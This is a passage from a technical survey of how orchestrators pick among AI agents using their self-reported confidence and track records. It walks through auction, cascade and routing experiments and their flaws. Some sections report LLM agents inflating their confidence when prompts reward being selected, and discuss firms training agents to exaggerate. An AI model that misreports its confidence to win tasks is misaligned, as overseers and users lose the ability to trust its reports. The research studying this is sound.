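| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.20 | −0.19 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.11 | −0.11 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.31 | −0.10 | 11 |

The models' pass rates range only from 75% to 81%, while their average confidence ranges from 61% to 93%. An orchestrator that compared these models by confidence would mostly be picking up differences in how they report confidence.

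The fourth column suggests a worse problem. Varying confidence from task to task did not improve the score for Gemini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2-pro, and it lowered the score for GPT-5-mini. Only the Claude models gained from it, and only slightly. Anyone who took these reports at face value would have lost nothing by replacing most of them with a constant. The variation could still rank tasks correctly but be too wide, which recalibration would fix.

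### From an estimate to a bid

Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated what each model should have bid, given its own estimates. A model that wins a task earns the agreed price if it succeeds and pays a $2 penalty if it fails. If its stated chance of success is *p* and it expects to spend *c* on tokens, it breaks even at a price of

(*c* + 2(1 − *p*))/*p*.

Each auction involved one model. The program drew a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, at random between $0 and $1. If the model bid less than the reserve price, it got the task and was paid the reserve price. The bid therefore affects whether the model gets the task but not the price, so the model's best strategy is to bid its true break-even price.

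A model that reports 93% confidence and ignores token costs bids about $0.15 and wins 85% of the time. At 80%, it bids $0.50 and wins half the time. At 67% or below, it bids at least $1 and never wins. GPT-5.2 reported 63% on average, which corresponds to a bid of $1.16. It won only 5.4% of its auctions, on tasks where it was more confident than usual, and missed most of the work it could have done. GPT-5.2-pro won 5.3%, and the two Claude models won a little under 30%.

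Gemini won 84.6%, and its published profit of $0.30 per task was the highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at $0.08. Gemini was bidding only against a random price, so it didn't take this work from the other models. But the result is awkward because it seems to show that overconfidence is profitable.

Overconfidence alone can lower a bidder's profit. Suppose a model always estimates a 92.9% chance of success but succeeds 80.6% of the time, which were Gemini's averages. Out of 100 tasks offered, it wins about 85 at an average price of $0.58. It earns $39 from the 68 it completes and pays $33 in penalties for the 16 it fails, which leaves about $0.06 per task offered. An equally skilled model that reports 80.6% wins only 52 tasks but makes $0.11 per task offered, because it turns down tasks priced too low to cover its expected penalties.

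The published profit seems to count the reserve price minus the bid for each success and nothing for each failure. That calculation gives $0.29 in this example, close to the reported $0.30. The bid includes an allowance for penalties, but it is based on Gemini's predicted failure rate (7%) instead of its actual one (19%). By the same calculation, a model that reported 100% confidence on every task would bid almost nothing and appear to earn as much as one that predicted exactly which tasks it could do. So although the auction results are good evidence that confidence determines which models get work, they don't reliably show which models would profit from it.

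### Telling a model its own record

Fradkin and Krishnan tried to improve the estimates by adding a short card to the prompt. The card listed the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average confidence, how much it usually underestimated its token use and, where there were enough examples, its record on the same software project.

Average confidence across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true pass rate of 79.0%, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Brier skill rose from −0.11 to −0.02. But average profit went from $0.085 per task to $0.082, and the gap to perfect foresight hardly changed. (These profits have the same accounting problem, so the small fall may not mean much.)

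The card told each model how good it was in general, which the orchestrator must already have known to write it. In their blog post *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that a market needs bids whose differences predict success on the particular task. Moran and Whiting tested for this with pairwise calibration and found almost no such relationship when comparing models of similar accuracy.

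### A market against a single router

The same six models then competed to carry out 50 of the tasks. For each task, every model submitted a price and an estimate of its chance of success. The orchestrator gave the task to the model whose bid had the highest expected value after prices, penalties and running costs. If that model failed, a different model got one more attempt.

| Who chose the model | Tasks solved out of 50 |
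|---|---|
| Nobody (always GPT-5.2) | 24 |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with each model's record added before bidding | 28 |
| One call to GPT-5.2-pro as router | 27 |

The router read the task and a list of the available models, with cost hints and summaries of their reputations, and picked one. Everything else was the same as in the second market run, so the comparison Fradkin and Krishnan intended is the router's 27 tasks against that run's 23. But the two market runs differ by six tasks, more than the gap between market and router, so the experiment doesn't establish that the router is better. It does show that the market had no advantage large enough to stand out. The market also needed several models to inspect every task, and its first run used 5.8 million tokens, against 4.4 million when GPT-5.2 did everything.

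Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop in the second run mainly to Gemini, which won more tasks by bidding aggressively and did badly on them. In that run, overconfidence did take work from better candidates. They think most of the market's gain over GPT-5.2 in the first run came from having several different models to try, which any selection method could take advantage of.

Working conditions mattered more than any of this. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks when it had a proper command line and could run tests and revise its patch. In the market, each attempt was a single patch written without feedback.

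### Why the winning report is too high

Even honest delegates with no tendency to overestimate will mislead an orchestrator that picks whichever one reports the highest chance of success. Suppose five delegates each have a 70% chance of completing a task, and each reports that chance with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest of the five reports will on average be about 82%, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the true chance. With ten delegates, it would be about 85%. The chosen delegate's chance of success is still 70%, because the orchestrator has only selected the report with the largest upward error.

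Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, describe this effect for decisions in general. Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose the delegates' true chances vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and reporting errors have a standard deviation of 10. Then only a fifth of the variation in reports is real (25/(25 + 100)), so the orchestrator should read a report of 82% as

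70 + 0.2 × (82 − 70) = 72.4%.

The adjustment doesn't change which of the five delegates looks best. The orchestrator should still pick the one with the highest report, which on average gives it a delegate with a 72.6% chance of success instead of 70%. But the adjustment can change whether the orchestrator should use that delegate. If Chow's rule requires 80%, the raw report of 82% passes and the adjusted one doesn't, so the orchestrator should use the fallback.

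When some delegates' reports are more erratic than others', choosing the highest report can favor a worse delegate. Suppose four delegates each have a 70% chance of success and typical errors of 5 points, while a fifth has a 60% chance and typical errors of 20 points. The fifth is the worst of the group, but it makes the highest report on about 23% of tasks, more than the 20% that would be an equal share. Moving each report toward the average, and moving it further for delegates with larger errors, would remove most of this advantage. The orchestrator can estimate the size of each delegate's errors from its track record.

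Correcting each delegate separately isn't enough if they are all estimating the same chance of success. Suppose five delegates have the same chance on any given task, which averages 70% across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each misjudges it by 10 points. On its own record, a delegate succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 90%. But if the other four report 70% for the same task, the best estimate is only 73%, because four of the five reports suggest an ordinary task. Auction theorists call this overestimate by the highest bidder the winner's curse. It is likely to be common among language models, which largely agree about which questions are hard. An orchestrator that reads only the winning bid ignores the losing bids, which are the best evidence that the winner is mistaken.

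### Agora's corrected bids

In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) built an auction in which a planning model splits a question into steps and every candidate model bids on each step by reporting its confidence from 0 to 1. The system corrects these bids in two stages before comparing them.

The static stage relies on graded answers to public benchmarks in maths, coding, common sense and visual reasoning. It groups these questions by similarity of meaning and fits a separate correction for each group, then sorts the results into bins. A new step gets the correction for the group it most resembles. The online stage adjusts the result during use. It takes the corrected confidence *p* and computes

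logit *p*′ = *α* logit *p* + *β*,

where *α* stretches or compresses the scale and *β* shifts it. After each step with a known outcome, the system moves *α* and *β* slightly in the direction that would have predicted the outcome better. Without reliable feedback, it skips this stage.

Each step goes to the model with the highest value of *p*^*γ* minus a weighted cost. The exponent *γ* is at most 1, so a difference between 95% and 99% counts for less than one between 50% and 60%. A larger weight on cost sends more work to cheaper models.

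Each test used two candidate models. The table shows accuracy or pass rate, and for SPIQA, a set of questions about figures in scientific papers, the share of answers with a high score.

| Test | Better single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
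| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (maths with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse on four of the five tests than using the better model alone. Correction turned all four losses into gains. However, the gain on SciCode was tiny, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Correction helps because it makes different models' confidence reports comparable. Grok 4.1's calibration error, for example, fell from 0.222 to 0.023.

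Bidding accounts for less of the gain than it appears from the table. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into steps raised the single model's score from 68.1% to 70.0% without any auction. The full system scored 71.9%, but with an online stage that received the correct answers as feedback, and Zhou, Leonardis and Feng describe this as an upper bound. Without that feedback, the system scored 70.7%, so corrected bids added 0.7 points to the score from splitting alone.

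It is also unclear how much the models' confidence contributes. The static stage learns how often each model is right on each kind of question, so it could favour the better model for that kind even if the model's confidence were meaningless. The paper doesn't include a version that uses only these averages and ignores the models' reports, which would show how much the reports add. It does have a similar comparison on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. A router that looked up the most similar past question, without using any reports from the models, scored 54.1, against 54.3 for Agora and 51.4 for the auction with raw confidence. The uncertainty range for Agora's score, 50.6 to 58.2, includes both of the other scores.

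The strongest evidence for the bids comes from SPIQA. Grok was better at finding the right figure and Qwen was better at reasoning about it. The auction sent 81% of the figure-finding tasks to Grok, though a fixed rule assigning each type of task to one model could have done that. But the auction also gave Qwen 32% of the reasoning tasks, and on those Qwen scored 64.2 against Grok's 53.2, a wider gap than between the two models overall. The corrected bids therefore helped identify which reasoning tasks suited Qwen.

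A simpler correction is to compare each model's confidence with its own usual level. In *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three small vision models take turns writing one answer. When the current writer's token probabilities fall too far below its norm, all three write the next 16 tokens, and the one furthest above its own norm takes over. This method scored 72.0% on a general test of image understanding, compared with 68.1% for the best single model. A debate among the models scored 73.2% but used six times as many tokens. Standardising confidence stops a habitually confident model from being chosen every time. It also erases real differences in skill, since a model that is usually right and one that is usually wrong both average zero on the standardised scale. That did little harm with three models of similar ability, but the method would work poorly for choosing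 between a strong delegate and a weak one.

### Payments that reward honest bids

Correction assumes that delegates keep reporting the same way after the orchestrator starts correcting them. A delegate that gains from being chosen may respond by exaggerating more. Economists have therefore looked for payment rules under which bidders do best by bidding truthfully.

*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) starts with a rule that gives the task to the agent claiming the highest chance of success and pays it a fixed sum if it succeeds. If attempts cost nothing, this rule fails because a higher claim can only help an agent, so every agent will claim 100%. The same happens under any rule whose payments are never negative.

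Their solution makes the payment depend on the outcome and on the runner-up's claim. If success is worth *V* and the runner-up claims *p*₂, the winner receives *V*(1 − *p*₂) if it succeeds and pays *Vp*₂ if it fails. A winner whose true chance is *p* then expects

*p* × *V*(1 − *p*₂) − (1 − *p*) × *Vp*₂ = *V*(*p* − *p*₂).

If *V* is $100 and the runner-up claims a 70% chance of success, the winner gains $30 if it succeeds and loses $70 if it fails. An agent with an 80% chance of success would make $10 on average, while one with a 60% chance that exaggerates to win would lose $10 on average. An agent's claim affects whether it wins but not what it earns if it does, so the agent has no reason to misstate its chance. The paper extends the rule to agents with different costs.

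Scoring each delegate's report with a proper scoring rule does not remove the need for such payments. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains why this scoring fails to keep reports honest when the report decides what happens next. The orchestrator sees only the chosen delegate's result, so it can score only that delegate. If the score is 1 minus the Brier score, delegates exaggerate their ability, because being chosen always earns something and staying out earns nothing. If the score is minus the Brier score, being chosen can only lower a delegate's score, so delegates claim to be useless.

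A delegate may also benefit from being chosen in ways unrelated to its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster with family ties to the hall's owner. If a small exaggeration tips the decision, the forecaster loses very little accuracy and gains the full benefit of the booking. Under the Brier score, exaggerating by *d* worsens the expected score by *d*². If being chosen is worth 0.04 on the same scale, any delegate within 20 percentage points of the cut-off gains by exaggerating. Boutilier proposes working out what the decision is worth to the forecaster and adjusting the payment to cancel it, so that the forecaster gains only from being accurate.

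### What an incentive means for a model

Language models aren't paid, so it isn't obvious that any of this applies to them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to payoffs that exist only as text in a prompt. Six agents, running Qwen and DeepSeek models, each found material for 200 web queries and estimated how likely it was to be relevant. The system used the material with the two highest estimates. The researchers then had the agents report again on the same material under different descriptions of what they stood to gain.

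When the described payoff rewarded selection, average confidence rose by 22 points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the agents that could raise themselves above the cut-off did so. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% of those agents still crossed the cut-off. This fits the theory that a score discourages large exaggerations but leaves small ones beneficial when they are enough to get an agent selected.

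The researchers also gave the agents a tool that calculated the payoff from each possible report. With the plain Brier score, 75% still crossed the cut-off, so better information about the payoffs didn't make the agents more honest. When the payoff cancelled the benefit of selection, as Boutilier suggests, only 2% crossed. The system graded a random sample of all the agents' material, including material it hadn't used, which avoids scoring only the winners. However, cancelling the benefit requires knowing its size. In simulations where the assumed benefit was off by 5%, this method selected the intended agents in the intended order only about 15% of the time. A variant that also charged agents for displacing others did so 46.5% of the time.

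A simpler option for an orchestrator that writes its own prompts is not to mention that confidence decides who gets the task. The models did not inflate their confidence under the neutral request. When they did inflate it, they were doing what the described payoffs called for, which is closer to obedience than greed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if a model's preferences depend on its prompt, then for any payment scheme there is some set of prompts under which at least one agent can do better by being dishonest. No scheme can therefore guarantee honesty under every prompt, but an orchestrator needs honesty only under the prompts its delegates actually receive.

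Other people may write those prompts. Fradkin and Krishnan expect future markets in which outside firms offer agents and pay their running costs. Those firms do get paid, and they can instruct or train their agents to exaggerate. Rules like the one from Porter and colleagues would then apply to the firm, which can lose money, so the agent's own motives would hardly matter.

Within one company, the training reward is the closest equivalent to payment, and rewarding correct answers together with a Brier score can teach a model to report its true chance of success. Profit in MarketBench's auction could serve the same purpose if every penalty were charged in full. It would then be a proper score, because honest bidding would maximise it whatever the true chance. This score reflects only decisions with thresholds between 67% and 100%, so it would teach a model to distinguish 85% from 95% but give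 it no reason to distinguish 20% from 60%. MarketBench appears to use a different profit figure, and training on that figure would teach a model to claim certainty about everything.

Selection can have the same effect as a reward without anyone training the model. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which 25 agents hire one another. Every six rounds, the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. The buyer must pay at least half of the winning bid even for bad work, so an agent that can attempt a task for less than half its bid profits from winning whether or not it succeeds. A market with that rule could fill up with agents that bid on every task. An orchestrator would select in the same way if it kept the delegates that win most often instead of those that succeed most often after winning.

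## Orchestrators that act on reported confidence and track records

Some orchestrators use the confidence that delegates report, either to assign tasks by auction or to help the agent receiving an answer decide how far to rely on it. Others ignore these reports and make their own estimates from past results. Researchers tested working systems of both kinds in 2026. Few of these experiments changed only the confidence signal while keeping the models, budget and training the same. Without that control, a gain can't be attributed to self-knowledge.

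### A team that passes on its confidence

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes MASCAL, a system in which one agent hands its work to another. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. A planner splits off the first step, finding out who directed the film. The first agent searches once, answers that step and sends a report to the second agent, which can search twice more before it answers the full question. If the first agent names the wrong director, the second will probably look up the wrong birthplace. The report also gives the probability that the first agent's answer is right.

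Both agents start as copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. After answering, an agent writes a short analysis of what could be wrong and then marks its confidence as high or low. The system takes the scores that the model's output layer gives to those two options, *z*ₕ for high and *z*ₗ for low, and computes

*c* = 1/(1 + e^−(*z*ₕ − *z*ₗ)).

A lead of 2.2 for "high" becomes a confidence of 90%.

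Training uses three signals. A correct answer earns a reward. The written analysis earns 1 minus the Brier score of the resulting confidence, which favours analyses that help separate right answers from wrong ones. A log loss directly adjusts the confidence in answers the model has already written. Log loss can encourage nonsense answers when it is part of the answer's reward, but here it affects only the confidence.

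Once the first agent is trained, the second agent trains on its reports. Papamarkou and colleagues proposed weighing such reports with Bayes' rule, but Fan and colleagues let the second agent learn how to respond to them. They find where it uses the confidence figure by deleting the figure from the report and recomputing the probability of every token the agent wrote. Tokens whose probability changes most get up to 1.5 times the usual weight in training.

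The researchers tested three arrangements. In a handoff, one agent reports to the next. In a fusion, two agents answer the same first step and a third reads both reports. In a review, one agent solves the whole problem and another checks the solution. The table gives average accuracy over several test sets. The last two rows show results for the finished system with the first agent's confidence either marked as unavailable or replaced with a random number.

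| | Handoff (search) | Fusion (search) | Review (logic) | Review (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained agent | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Trained team, no confidence | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| MASCAL, random confidence | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

In the handoff, the team without confidence did worse than a single agent, and MASCAL beat that team by 11.5 points. Hiding the confidence removed 9 of those points. The second agent also searched more when the first agent's confidence was low.

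The result was different in reviews, where hiding the confidence lowered scores by only 0.3 points in logic and 1.3 in maths. MASCAL's lead over the team without confidence was 2.7 and 5.8 points, so most of that lead must come from the training, which may have made both agents better at solving or checking problems. A reviewer has more to check than an agent that receives a director's name, because it can judge a solution by reading it. Random confidence did real harm in reviews, so the reviewers were paying attention to the number even though they did almost as well without it.

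The 9-point difference in the handoff may overstate what confidence adds, because the second agent was trained with the first agent's confidence and then tested without it. A comparison with a team trained the same way but never shown that confidence would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. MASCAL is good evidence that a trained confidence signal helps the next agent. However, Fan and colleagues didn't check whether another model reading the same report could have supplied an equally good probability, so it's unclear whether the signal has to come from the delegate itself.

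Unreliable confidence reports can make a team less accurate than having no reports at all. When the researchers left out the log loss while training the last agent in the fusion, accuracy fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the team without confidence. When the agents wrote their confidence as a number, as in RLCR, accuracy in the handoff was 50.0%, and the first agent's AUROC on logic problems was 0.50. This matters for orchestrators that use delegates through a commercial interface, because MASCAL needs access to the output layer's scores and the ability to train the agents.

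The benefit shrank in longer chains. With agents trained on a single handoff, MASCAL scored 37.9% on three-step questions, compared with 32.4% for the team without confidence. On four-step questions, the scores were 20.2% and 17.2%.

### Withholding answers and checking them again

MASCAL's final answer also comes with a confidence score, which an orchestrator can use to withhold doubtful answers. On the 20% of questions where the system was most confident, accuracy was between 86% and 97%, depending on the arrangement, compared with 59% to 79% on all questions.

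Rechecking doubtful answers helped far less. Fan and colleagues sent the least confident 20% of answers back through the same system for another round of searching. Accuracy in the handoff rose by 0.74 points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17 points. Confidence clearly picked out the answers worth rechecking, but the gain was less than one extra correct answer per 100 questions.

The final confidence in the handoff has an AUROC of 0.82. If it follows the bell curves that Li and Steyvers assume, we estimate that about 16 of the 20 least confident answers are wrong. A second attempt therefore corrected, on balance, about 5% of these errors. The system mostly failed again on questions it had already failed, as GPT-5 did on Mehta's software repairs, so another run of the same agents was a poor fallback.

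### Cascades that compare two models

In a cascade, the fallback is a stronger model. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) describes a rule for when to use it. The small model's answer stands if its calibrated confidence is at least as high as the large model's measured accuracy. If the large model is right 85% of the time, the small one has to be at least 85% sure. This threshold is the switch point from Li and Steyvers's formula, and the rule likewise assumes that the large model does as well on the questions it receives as it does on average.

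Hao, Lu and colleagues avoid that assumption in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026). They calibrate both models on a graded sample, sort the questions into equal groups by the small model's confidence, and measure how much more confident the large model is in each group. If the small model averages 90% in a group and the large model 93%, they keep the small model's answers because the large model adds little. They send a group's questions to the large model if the averages are 40% and 75%, but not if they are 40% and 42%, even though the small model is equally unsure in both cases.

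With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, this cascade rule did better than random choice and a learned router on all five test sets. Hao and colleagues measure the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that each method recovers, averaged over every share of questions sent to the large model. Random choice scores 0.50, while the cascade scored 0.70 on exam questions and 0.75 on school maths. The comparison isolates the value of the confidence signal well because it keeps both models and the number of calls to the large model the same. But the signal is token probability, and an orchestrator with the same graded sample could count how often each model is right in each group.

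The groups also have to mean the same thing on new tasks. For image classifiers, the score fell from 0.80 on ordinary photographs to 0.54 on the same kind of photograph with heavy artificial fog, which is hardly better than random choice.

### A less accurate model with better confidence

The cascades that come closest to testing accuracy against self-knowledge are in Burleigh (2026), *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, a study from the online education charity Khan Academy. The task was to decide whether a student's conversation about a maths problem met a marking criterion, and three experts had judged each of the 2,100 cases. A small model gave a verdict and reported its confidence. If its confidence was below a threshold, a larger model from the same company gave the verdict instead. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance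 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The cascade costs below come from his prices and hand-over rates.

| Small model | Its accuracy | Its AUROC | Kappa alone | Kappa of cascade | Kappa of large model | Cases handed over | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.86 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | $2.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.68 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | $1.09 |
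| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | $3.54 |

Gemini is more accurate than GPT, but its reported confidence is less useful. It gave only three different figures in 2,100 cases, nearly all close to 100%. The Gemini cascade was measurably worse than its large model, while the other two cascades were not. Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal, more than accuracy alone, determines whether a cascade works.

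An orchestrator choosing among the three would still take Gemini over GPT, because the Gemini cascade agreed with the experts more often and cost less than a third as much. The GPT cascade came close to its large model partly because that model scored low itself. Gemini's reported confidence was crude, but using it to hand over 13% of the cases still closed about 60% of the gap to its large model. Claude Haiku was the best of the three on both accuracy and discrimination, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

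The comparison changes the small model, the fallback and the prices at once. A cleaner test would pair each small model with the same large one. All six models judged every case, so this test would need no new runs.

Burleigh's figures also show why the large model's average accuracy is a poor threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.82 on all cases but only 0.47 on those Haiku handed over. Some of the drop comes from the cases themselves, since the models were less confident where the experts disagreed.

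*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a more extreme failure than Gemini's. After training on its own outputs with a common method, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reported 100% confidence while only 58% of its answers were right. The paper suggests using a better-calibrated version as the first stage of a cascade but leaves testing this to later work.

### Confidence that shapes a router's training

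OI-MAS, described in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), calculates a model's confidence from its token probabilities, so no delegate has to report it. At each step, one part of a router picks a role, such as writer or checker, and another picks one of four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Training penalizes the router for wrong final answers and for expensive choices, multiplying the penalty for expense by the chosen model's confidence. The router therefore learns to try a cheaper option when the model was confident, while expense counts for less when it was unsure. After training, the router bases its choices on the question, the work so far and the role.

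OI-MAS averaged 78.2% accuracy over five test sets, compared with 73.5% for the best competing system and 68.7% for the largest model alone. Much of that lead may come from using several roles and models. When the researchers removed the confidence weighting, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.5% on medical questions and from 91.6% to 87.4% on programming tasks. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 119 items each, so the drops would amount to three medical questions and five programming tasks.

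Confidence is never more than 1, so removing the weighting also raises the penalty for expense at every step. That should make the router choose cheaper models and make more mistakes. Costs did fall, by 6% and 8%. A smaller fixed penalty might have worked as well as one that follows confidence, but the paper doesn't report that comparison at matched cost. Using the largest model for every role gave the highest accuracy in the same tests, 81.5% and 93.3%, at about 1.8 times the cost.

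### Mixing self-ratings with results

MetaCogAgent combines a delegate's own estimate with its record. Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions to make a reasoning agent, a retrieval agent and a coding agent. Tasks go to the three in turn, whatever the subject. Before starting, the agent states its confidence, and the system computes

0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate on this type of task.

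If the assigned agent's combined score, based on its stated confidence and its track record, is below 50%, the other agents rate themselves and the one with the highest score takes over. If no agent reaches 50%, all three answer and the system takes a weighted vote. In one example, the coding agent received a task about the expected value of a probability distribution. Its stated confidence was 45% and its record on maths was 27%, which gave a combined score of 38%. The reasoning agent scored 72% and solved the task. The system treats a gap of more than 30 points between an agent's stated confidence and its record as a warning, and raises the threshold.

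Wang and Shu report 82.4% accuracy on 700 tasks, against 77.1% for a majority vote of the three agents and 73.7% for AutoGen, a standard framework for agent conversations. Accuracy fell to 78.1% without stated confidence and to 79.2% when the records stopped updating, which suggests that each adds something the other lacks.

The design is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence that it works. The reported figures are inconsistent. Without reassignment, each agent does the tasks it receives in turn, which is also how the paper describes a baseline that scored 61.8%. Yet the paper gives 77.3% for the system without reassignment. It also reports only 1,382 model calls, when a self-rating and an answer for each of 700 tasks would take 1,400, even before any extra ratings for the 218 reassigned tasks. In addition, GPT-4 wrote the tasks, and every result comes from a single run.

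### Records kept by context

An orchestrator can also keep the estimates itself. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) argues that one rating per skill hides too much, because an agent that is good at short edits may be bad at changes that span a whole program. The system therefore keeps a separate record for each combination of agent, skill and context, where context means how hard the task is, whether its steps depend on one another and whether it needs tools.

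Each record counts successes and failures. With a success rate of *μ* over *n* tasks, the agent's score is

*μ* − *γ* × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)/(*n* + 1)).

The square root measures how uncertain the success rate is, and *γ*, which Qiao sets to 0.5, controls the penalty for that uncertainty. The coordinating agent hands part of the job to another agent only if that agent's score is at least 0.05 higher than its own.

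Suppose the orchestrator must choose between a delegate with 9 successes in 10 tasks and one with 80 in 100. The first scores 0.9 − 0.5 × √(0.09/11), or 0.855. The second scores 0.8 − 0.5 × √(0.16/101), or 0.780. The orchestrator therefore chooses the first delegate despite the penalty for its shorter record, and *γ* would have to be nearly 2 to reverse the choice.

The result is closer if the records don't start empty. In CADMAS-CTX, each record begins with a few imaginary results that match the delegate's claim about its ability. The table shows the scores if that claim counts as much as two task results.

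| Starting point | 9 successes in 10 | 80 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No prior claim | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Both claim 50% | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| Both claim 95% | 0.868 | 0.783 |

If the second delegate is the coordinator, it keeps the task in the middle row and hands it over in the other two. A system built on track records can therefore still depend on self-reports while a record is short, though they hardly matter after 100 tasks.

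It is less clear that the orchestrator should penalise uncertainty at all. With claims of 50%, the best estimates of the two success rates are 83% and 79%, and there is about a 68% chance that the first delegate is better. For a single task, only the expected success rate matters, so the orchestrator should pick the first. A penalty makes more sense when the orchestrator is choosing the best of many short records, since luck probably contributed to the top one.

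Over many tasks, the penalty can also stop the orchestrator from learning. If a good new delegate fails its first task, its score drops and it gets no more work of that kind, so its record never recovers. Saketos and colleagues could use a pessimistic rule because every answer their system declined went to an expert, who revealed whether the answer was right. CADMAS-CTX, by contrast, learns only about the agent it picks. Qiao's argument that losses level off over time relies on standard results for rules that add a bonus for uncertainty. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty instead removes the experimentation those results depend on.

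Old results can mislead as well, because the system never discards them. If a delegate with 90 successes in 100 tasks gets a new version that succeeds only 20% of the time, its average takes about 75 more tasks to fall to 60%. Wang and Shu's records move a tenth of the way towards each new result, so they would fall to 60% in about six tasks, but they are also noisier. If a delegate's success rate stays at 80%, such a record is typically off by about 9 percentage points, as an average over only 19 tasks would be.

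### What separate records achieved

On GAIA, three agents running GPT-4o answered 44.2% of questions correctly with CADMAS-CTX, 38.1% with fixed skill ratings and 35.4% with AutoGen. CADMAS-CTX used GAIA's own difficulty levels as the context, which an orchestrator wouldn't normally know. On the hardest level, the agents answered 18.0% correctly with CADMAS-CTX and 5.1% with fixed ratings. On the easiest, there was almost no difference between the two.

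Qiao attributes the gain mainly to caution on the hardest questions, those at Level 3, but most of it probably came from Level 2. The paper lists 25 questions at Level 2 and 86 at Level 3, which would put Level 2 accuracy above 100%, so the two counts are probably swapped. If so, the two Level 3 success rates correspond to about one and about four or five correct answers out of 25, and roughly two thirds of the overall gain came from Level 2, for which the paper gives no scores.

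On SWE-bench Lite, two agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one set up for quick edits and the other for working across a whole project. Fixed ratings solved 22.3% of the repairs, separate records without a penalty 26.5%, and separate records with one 31.4%. Nearly all the improvement was on repairs with dependent steps, where success rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. With fixed ratings, the quick editor's success on simple repairs had earned it the difficult ones too. (The totals don't quite match the results for the two kinds of repair. Weighted by the stated number of each, the gain is about 7 points instead of 9.)

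Context labels have to be roughly right. Success was 29.5% when 70% of the labels were correct, but 21.8% when half were, which is slightly worse than with fixed ratings. More detailed contexts lowered accuracy because they left too few results in each record. On GAIA, accuracy fell from 44.2% with 3 contexts to 39.5% with 12.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of task also helps little when one delegate is good at nearly everything. Qiao compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the easy ones and 38.0% of the hard ones, while Claude solved 89.5% and 56.5%. Always using Claude would solve 75.0% overall, and picking the better model for each difficulty level would solve 75.9%.

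### Telling orchestrators about their peers

CADMAS-CTX uses a formula to act on the records. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested language models as orchestrators that could read such records and decide for themselves what to do. Eleven models from seven companies each served as orchestrator on GAIA, τ-bench and a test of software function calls, for a total of 23,375 task runs. The orchestrator could do everything itself or send parts to any other model in the pool.

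The researchers first ran all the models on a separate fifth of the tasks to learn how often each succeeded at seven skills, such as finding information or calculating. They then gave orchestrators information about their peers in five ways. For each delegation they scored, they checked whether the orchestrator had picked the model with the best record on the relevant skill. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often orchestrators did so.

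| Information about peers | Picked the best-suited peer | Delegations scored | Well-placed delegations | Delegations per 100 GAIA tasks | GAIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 | 48 | 41 | 40.7% |
| Summary of public claims, in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 | 17 | 28 | 39.5% |
| Track records, in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 | 52 | 31 | 40.3% |
| Summaries by two other models, in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 | 36 | 29 | 39.3% |
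| Track records, on request | 29.5% | 122 | 36 | 19 | 40.8% |

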